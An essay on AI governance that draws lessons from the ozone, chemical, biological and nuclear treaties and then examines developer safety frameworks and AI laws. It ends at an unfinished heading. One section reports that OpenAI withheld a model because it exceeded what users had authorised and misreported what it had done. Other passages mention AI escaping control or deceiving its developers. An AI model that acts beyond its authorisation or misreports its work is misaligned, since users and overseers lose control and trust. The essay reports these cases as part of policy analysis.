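Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. They hardly react with anything, which made them seem harmless. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability was the danger. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

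Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. More of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer then reaches people on the ground.

For eleven years, damage to the ozone layer was mostly a prediction. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and observation but not to cut production of ozone-destroying gases. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987, while scientists were still working out what caused the hole, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to limit the gases.

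### How the treaty tightened

The original treaty covered only five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The 1987 text, available in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, required members to cut their use of CFCs to half the 1986 level by mid-1998.

Halving was too little. Let B be the amount of a gas in the atmosphere, E the yearly emissions and τ the gas's average lifetime. Then

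dB/dt = E − B/τ.

For CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, the atmospheric lifetime τ is about 55 years, so the atmosphere loses about 1/55, or 1.8%, of the gas each year. The amount grows as long as emissions exceed that loss. In the mid-1980s emissions were well over twice the loss, so halving them would have slowed the build-up without stopping it.

The treaty's most useful feature was probably its procedure for correcting such mistakes. Expert panels regularly assess the science and the available substitutes, and members can then tighten the limits on any chemical already listed. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as later amended, they must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds all members, including those who opposed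 it, and normally takes effect after six months. Through a series of these decisions, members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Richer countries had to reduce their use of CFCs to 25% of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

A country could still have stayed outside the treaty and sold CFCs to everyone else. The treaty discouraged this from the start by restricting members' trade with non-members. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer customers and suppliers, until staying out made little commercial sense. The trade limits made the problem more like Barrett's coordination game, in which each country is willing to act once the others do.

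Poorer countries had a fair complaint, because richer ones had produced most of the gases and now wanted everyone to pay for replacements. The 1987 text offered them little beyond technical assistance. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover the costs of switching, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, just over half of it in new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

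The phase-out also depended on substitutes. NOAA, the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, attributes the treaty's success to broad compliance and to the substitutes that industry developed. A ban guaranteed customers for those substitutes, which gave chemical companies a reason to support it. The substitutes did not have to be perfect. The first ones, HCFCs, also destroy ozone, though much less of it. The next ones, HFCs, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to extend it to HFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production of HFCs peaked in 2023.

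By the Secretariat's count, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The gases already in the air will take decades to disappear. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization forecasts that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

An exemption in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Factories may still use the banned gases as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical leakage at 3.6% and found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If leaks continue at this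 rate, they could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The exemption was reasonable under the original assumptions, but nobody closed it when both turned out to be wrong.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and by those reports they had stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010. Scientists can check the total without visiting a factory. NOAA (2021) describes how two networks measure the air at 13 remote sites around the world and work out emissions from the gas's concentration, its yearly change and its lifetime. In its simplest form, this means rearranging the equation above:

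E = dB/dt + B/τ.

From 2017 to 2018, the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell by only 0.3%. Since the atmosphere removes about 1.8% a year, emissions must have been replacing about 1.5%. Some of these emissions came from old foam and refrigeration equipment, but those leaks should have been shrinking. The decline in CFC-11 should have been speeding up, but it had been slowing since about 2013.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA announced the discrepancy. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that CFC-11 emissions from 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above the average for 2002 to 2012. The most likely explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

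*Blowing It* (2018), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Traders told EIA that most of China's foam industry still used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

Meanwhile, researchers were tracing the gas using monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which sometimes catch plumes of pollution from the mainland. They combined these measurements with computer models of the wind to estimate where each plume had come from. They reported in Dialogue Earth that eastern China's emissions from 2014 to 2017 were more than double those from 2008 to 2012, an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the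 global rise.

The Chinese government inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and the country's plastics association called on companies to boycott illegal foam chemicals. The inspectors found far too little production to explain the measurements. But by 2019 yearly emissions had fallen from about 15,000 to 5,000 tonnes in eastern China, and from about 70,000 to 52,000 tonnes worldwide. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, conclude that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because of the timely reporting and the response in China.

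The cheating went on for about five years before anyone announced it, which counts as "timely" only because the gas does its damage over decades. Scientists have never located the source of the remaining emissions. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* suggests that they probably came from somewhere the monitoring stations do not cover. In November 2026, treaty members discussed building more stations and taking stronger measures against illegal trade, but could not agree on either.

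### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, prohibits countries from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Atmospheric measurements cannot detect nerve gas shells stored in a bunker, so this ban relies on inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Each member first declares its weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors then check the declarations and verify the destruction. A member that suspects another of hiding something can request a challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notification and which the accused country cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so a few friendly governments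 cannot block it.

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical munitions at a plant in Kentucky. According to OPCW (2023), inspectors had by then verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. The United States had begun destroying its stockpile before the convention took effect 26 years earlier, so even a government that wants to disarm may need decades to do it safely.

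The destruction covered only declared stockpiles. Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* notes that some states may still keep secret reserves, and four countries had not joined the convention. Syria joined in 2013 during its civil war, but its government went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW established this and suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but it could do little more. Serious punishment was a matter for the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect the Syrian government. The United States has since accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. As of 2024 the OPCW had not formally investigated, because it considered the evidence it had received insufficient.

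In both the CFC-11 and Syrian cases, outsiders discovered the cheating and published the evidence. China's government could stop the foam makers without giving up much, whereas Syria's government was itself the cheater and was fighting a war for its survival. Inspectors can show other countries that a government has broken its promise, but those countries must still be willing and able to respond.

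### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans weapons as terrible as chemical ones, but it created no inspection body. Members report on their own laboratories and are supposed to resolve suspicions by consulting one another.

The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues recount that Biopreparat, which ran it, operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox virus and prepared some of these agents for use in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had itself proposed eradicating smallpox, and it was making the virus as a weapon when most of the world had stopped vaccinating against it. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

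Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification for this failure. Inspections would surely have made it harder to hide 50,000 people, but they might not have been enough, because a vaccine laboratory has much of the equipment needed to grow a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification system proposed by other countries, partly because a cheating country could still have hidden work at sites it didn't have to declare. American officials also worried about exposing companies' secrets. Both objections could apply to inspecting AI developers.

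Governments have managed the nuclear threat without ending it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for now, while other members promise not to build any and accept international inspections. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but several countries have built weapons outside it. Iran, a member, began a secret nuclear programme that an opposition group exposed in 2002.

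In 1946 the United States proposed an earlier and far more ambitious plan, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them attributes the rejection to Soviet fears of permanent American dominance. By that work's account, the later treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. Similarly, a country is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that would keep it permanently behind its rival.

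### Conditions that helped

Seven conditions helped past campaigns finish, though no campaign fully met all seven. There have been too few campaigns to show which conditions are essential, and a strong condition can sometimes make up for a weak one. For example, the ozone fund brought in countries that had little reason of their own to pay for substitutes.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. At a 2023 summit in Britain, over 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from both misuse and misalignment. Training also depends on specialised chips, which some works in Hatz's review compare to the uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear bombs. One of these works, "Chips for Peace", proposes that a group of countries regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out. This resembles the Montreal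 Protocol's combination of payments and trade limits.

AI differs most from CFCs in what a cheat could gain. An illegal CFC factory made foam slightly cheaper, while an illegal AI project might give a country or company a decisive lead over all its rivals, and even a small chance of that could justify great effort to hide it. AI is closer to biological weapons than to CFCs in this respect and in how closely dangerous work resembles legitimate work.

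| Condition | Past campaigns | Does frontier AI have it? | Argument that it does | Argument that it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed harm | People could count smallpox deaths and measure the ozone hole | Partly | Major governments have acknowledged the risks | Experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and none has happened yet |
| Substitute | Other gases replaced CFCs, and armies had other weapons | Partly | Specialised or less capable AI could provide many of the benefits | Nothing known to be safe offers all that superintelligence might |
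| Few producers | A limited number of companies made CFCs, and few states declared chemical weapons | Yes, for now | Few developers can train frontier models | Costs are falling, and anyone can copy an open-weight model |
| Detectable breach | CFCs showed up in the air, but Biopreparat stayed hidden for years | Partly | Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity | Software is easy to hide, and better methods need fewer chips |
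| Leverage over outsiders | Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members | Partly | Countries that control the chip supply could withhold it | The outsider could be a great power with its own chips and models |
| Payment for losers | Richer countries helped pay for CFC substitutes and smallpox vaccination | Not yet | Members could share AI's benefits with countries that hold back | The biggest losers might be the richest companies and most powerful states, which are hard to compensate |
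| Low value of cheating | Illegal CFC-11 saved foam makers a little money | No | A cheat who loses control of its AI would suffer with everyone else | A cheat who expects to keep control could hope for enormous wealth and power |

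## How safety practices spread among AI developers

A developer can gain a great deal by skipping safety measures, but recruits may turn it down, customers may leave, and lawmakers may ask why it cannot do what a competitor already does. In a race to the top, these competitive pressures lead developers to copy or exceed each other's safety measures. This is the quickest of the five levers to start using because it needs no law or treaty, and Anthropic has built much of its strategy on it.

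Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks people who accept a job there because of a responsible practice to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Amodei is not a neutral source, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. The pressure can still work, though, as long as rivals believe they are losing staff.

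### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or cut corners. The table gives the first developer's payoff in each case, in made-up units. If only one developer is careful, it gets 0, because it pays for safety and loses business to its rival. The rival gets g.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
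| First developer cuts corners | g | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Care then pays 4p on average, and cutting corners pays gp + (1 − p). Care is the better choice when

4p > gp + (1 − p), which simplifies to p(5 − g) > 1.

If g is 3, care is better whenever p is above one half. If g is 5, the left side is zero, so cutting corners is better however trustworthy the rival is. The first case is a coordination game and the second is a prisoner's dilemma, a distinction Barrett drew in disease eradication.

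A race to the top is an attempt to lower g, the payoff from cutting corners while a rival is careful, from 5 to 3. Lost recruits, lost customers and the threat of legal trouble all reduce this payoff. The first careful developer adds to the pressure by showing that a safeguard is practical, so its rivals can no longer claim otherwise. These pressures only need to bring g below 4, the developer's payoff when both are careful.

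Reducing the burden of safeguards can also change the outcome. If published research added 1.5 to a careful developer's payoff whatever the rival did, the payoff from care would be 1.5 + 4p. With g at 5, the payoff from cutting corners would be 1 + 4p, so care would be better at any value of p. In Gan's racing model, however, developers use part of any such improvement to go faster.

Even when g is 3, two developers who distrust each other can get stuck cutting corners. If each is sure that the other will cut corners, being careful yields 0 and cutting corners yields 1. They need some evidence of each other's behaviour, and more rivals make this harder. If a developer benefits from being careful only when all four of its rivals are careful, and the rivals choose independently, each rival must have about an 84% chance of being careful for the chance that all four are careful to reach 50%.

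### From one policy to twelve

Developers could provide some of that evidence by publishing a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

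At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve did so. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the promise nor published a framework. In early 2026, Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Several of the companies without frameworks are Chinese developers of open-weight models, so counting companies understates the gap in coverage.

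Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason safety practices spread. Seven companies had already made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy appeared, and governments convened the Seoul summit. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Much of the pressure probably came from governments, with Anthropic's policy serving as the template. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on that template.

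The evidence is clearer for classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated the full set of protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. Some other companies now use similar classifiers. Anthropic took the risk of testing whether the method was practical, and its competitors could benefit from the result.

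### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and her colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

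A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of these practices has been promised by at least one company, so most of the others could improve a great deal by copying them. The race to the top has spread frameworks much further than it has spread the best practices within them.

The shortfall is largest in governance, where the median score is 20% and a company that copied all the best practices would score 75%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal committee of executives responsible for AI risk, but hardly any other company has anything similar. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where the best practices combined would score only 39%. Better methods may not exist yet. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI, the danger a pivotal process is meant to end,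 is 6%.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The standard is also deliberately demanding, since it compares a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

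### How far companies kept their word

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered the 30 questions for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

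Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The later companies may have signed mainly to avoid standing out, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. If so, the scores may reflect differences between the companies more than changes in their behaviour. The study did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed.

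Scores varied widely between commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. But the average score for protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score 67%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government.

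This is roughly what the game would predict. Recruits and customers can reward only the safety measures they know about, so a company loses little by neglecting one that outsiders can't see. A hidden measure also gives rivals no reason to believe that the company is careful. Competition is therefore likely to spread visible measures faster than hidden ones, even when the hidden ones matter more.

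### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. This implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026.

When Anthropic explained the change, it reviewed its original hopes for the policy. It had hoped the policy would force it to develop safeguards in time, and it says this worked, citing the classifiers. It had also hoped that competitors would follow, and they did, but two other hopes mostly failed.

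One of Anthropic's hopes was that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to act. In practice, Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had reached that level. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

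Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the necessary safeguards became too difficult for one company, but it found that American policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of its own policy.

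The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones. Many people had understood the promise as binding, and some lost trust in the company when Anthropic dropped it. Williams and Freund also point out that such a promise gives a company a reason not to admit that its model has crossed a threshold, because the company would then have to pause.

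Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, and they noted that it had not lowered any safeguard already in place. But they also thought that a real pause by a leading developer would have been a much stronger warning to the rest of the world than a company admitting high risk in a report and carrying on. Other companies might also cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

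In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals with target dates. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its weapons classifiers. Publishing goals therefore seems to have some effect, although Anthropic both chose this goal and judged that it had met it.

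Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors, listed in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In these commitments, "highly capable" describes a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
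| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

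A conditional promise can suit a race to the top because, in the game, a developer has more reason to be careful if it knows that its rival will match its care. But only Anthropic's first two commitments require delay. The first applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the second when its competitors all have strong protections, so neither applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. That is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level on Epoch AI's index, so the first commitment would probably not have applied. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it has not promised to.

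The later revisions have been smaller. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to Anthropic (2026). Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of risk reports. Version 3.4, from July 2026, narrowed the threshold for automated research, which no longer counts as crossed if AI only keeps overall progress from slowing. Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current.

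### What followed when Anthropic reached a threshold

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company is heading.

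Anthropic may have reached this point earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's doubt illustrates how hard it is to tell when the "if" in an if-then commitment has come true, a weakness that Anthropic had itself described.

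Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, the policy requires it to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse complete records of its critical AI development work, test its models' alignment and its own safeguards, and submit its risk reports to outside review, but not to slow down. The policy recommends a stronger measure for the whole industry, without requiring it: developers should argue convincingly that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

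Anthropic nevertheless slowed down somewhat. On 30 November Amodei revealed that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards laws he would like to see, and the policy did not require them.

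He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is probably a substantial commercial sacrifice, but even at the rate in Gan's illustration, where the hazard halves every 2.9 months, six weeks would reduce the hazard by only 28%.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made a comparable sacrifice two months earlier, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October and expected a major improvement on its predecessor, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what users had authorised and the other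 of whether it honestly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a product because of an alignment test, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do when safety and profit conflict. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The loss was also brief, because by November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was roughly level with the best model in the world. OpenAI therefore lost much less than the game's payoff of 0 for the careful developer implies.

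The two companies may have influenced each other. In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of some other large AI companies soon supported this call. OpenAI cancelled its model about two weeks later, and Anthropic announced a delay in November. But the companies might have acted in much the same way without watching each other, since both were seeing their models become more capable and harder to control, and OpenAI had also paused development of other models over similar concerns.

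### Leading the race in order to slow it

Amodei thinks a company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices when it is in the lead, though he grants that it can still set an example from second place. He acknowledges a drawback to Anthropic's strategy, which is that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the improvement in safety practices justifies the acceleration.

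The disagreement depends partly on how much extra influence a developer gains by being in the lead. G42's experience gives Amodei some support, because the company is far from the frontier and almost nobody has copied its risk committee, although it is a good example. But one case proves little, and other developers have not copied most of Anthropic's better practices either. Those practices also might not be enough even if everyone adopted them. In the game, two careful developers get the best joint result by assumption, but real developers could all meet the same standard and still build something they cannot control.

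Voluntary standards also leave every decision with the company that stands to profit. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not have responsibility for such a choice. OpenAI's framework reserves all final decisions for its leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Its leaders could have released the model despite the test results, and a competitor with a similar model might have done so.

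## How law turns promises into obligations

OpenAI's leaders chose to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. A law can turn such a choice into a duty, even for companies that never promised anything. Legislators usually take something the more careful companies already do and make it compulsory for the rest. The effect depends on how much the law requires.

| Step | What the law adds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
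| Disclosure | Developers must publish their safety practices, and officials can punish silence or lies | A developer can comply by publishing a feeble policy |
| Duty to follow one's own framework | Breaking a published safety promise becomes an offence | The developer still writes the promise and can water it down |
| Outside audit | Somebody else checks whether the safeguards work | The developer may receive a bad report and carry on |
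| Licensing | The developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model | The permission may depend on the wrong tests |
| Power to stop | Officials can halt a training run or withdraw a model | They have to notice the danger in time and be willing to act |

Licensing makes the biggest change. A developer who could otherwise go ahead unless somebody objected must wait for approval, so a slow regulator delays the model instead of missing the danger.

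A law that requires a developer to follow its own framework is only as strong as that framework. Given the low scores in SaferAI's study, strictly enforcing a typical framework would still set a low minimum standard.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The rules cover anyone who supplies such a model in the EU, wherever they are based.

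These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

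The Act describes the duties in a few lines. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

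Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the AI Office in some other way that it meets the same duties. This makes the Code much stronger than the promises companies made in Seoul, even though much of the content is similar.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

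SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure, and places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model they release. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic risk.

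The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and it expressly includes incidents in which an AI escapes its developer's control. So it covers the danger that a pivotal process is meant to end. But a company may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law.

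The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, brought most of the text into line with SB 53, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed the start to 1 January 2027. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

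### How much the fines deter

In both states the attorney general can sue, and in California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in about 53 minutes. Europe's penalty of 3% of annual turnover is more serious, since it equals about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size.

Let G be what a developer gains by breaking a rule, F the fine and q the chance of having to pay it. If money is all that matters, breaking the rule pays when

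G > qF.

Suppose that skipping a safety test lets a company release a model six weeks early, and the model raises revenue by a quarter. The company gains a quarter of 42 days' revenue, or 10.5 days' worth. The largest European fine is about 11 days' revenue, so it would only just exceed the gain even if the company were certain to pay it. With a 50% chance of paying, the expected fine is about 5.5 days' revenue, and the company gains by skipping the test. The Commission calculates the fine on the previous year's turnover, so a company that doubles its revenue every year would lose only half as many days of current revenue.

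This leaves out a good deal, including that a company can commit several violations at once and may fear the scandal more than the fine. In California the scandal is probably the main deterrent, because SB 53 gives employees and journalists a document to compare with what the company does.

### China

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, it needs approval similar to a licence before launching a chatbot. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and impose fines under other laws on data and cybersecurity. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also calls in general terms for monitoring AI risks.

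The assessments focus on what a chatbot tells people, especially about politics. A model could pass them and still be able to help build a biological weapon or deceive its developers. But the Chinese government can already withhold approval, so it could add tests for catastrophic risk more quickly than a country that must first create a licensing system.

### The White House Accord

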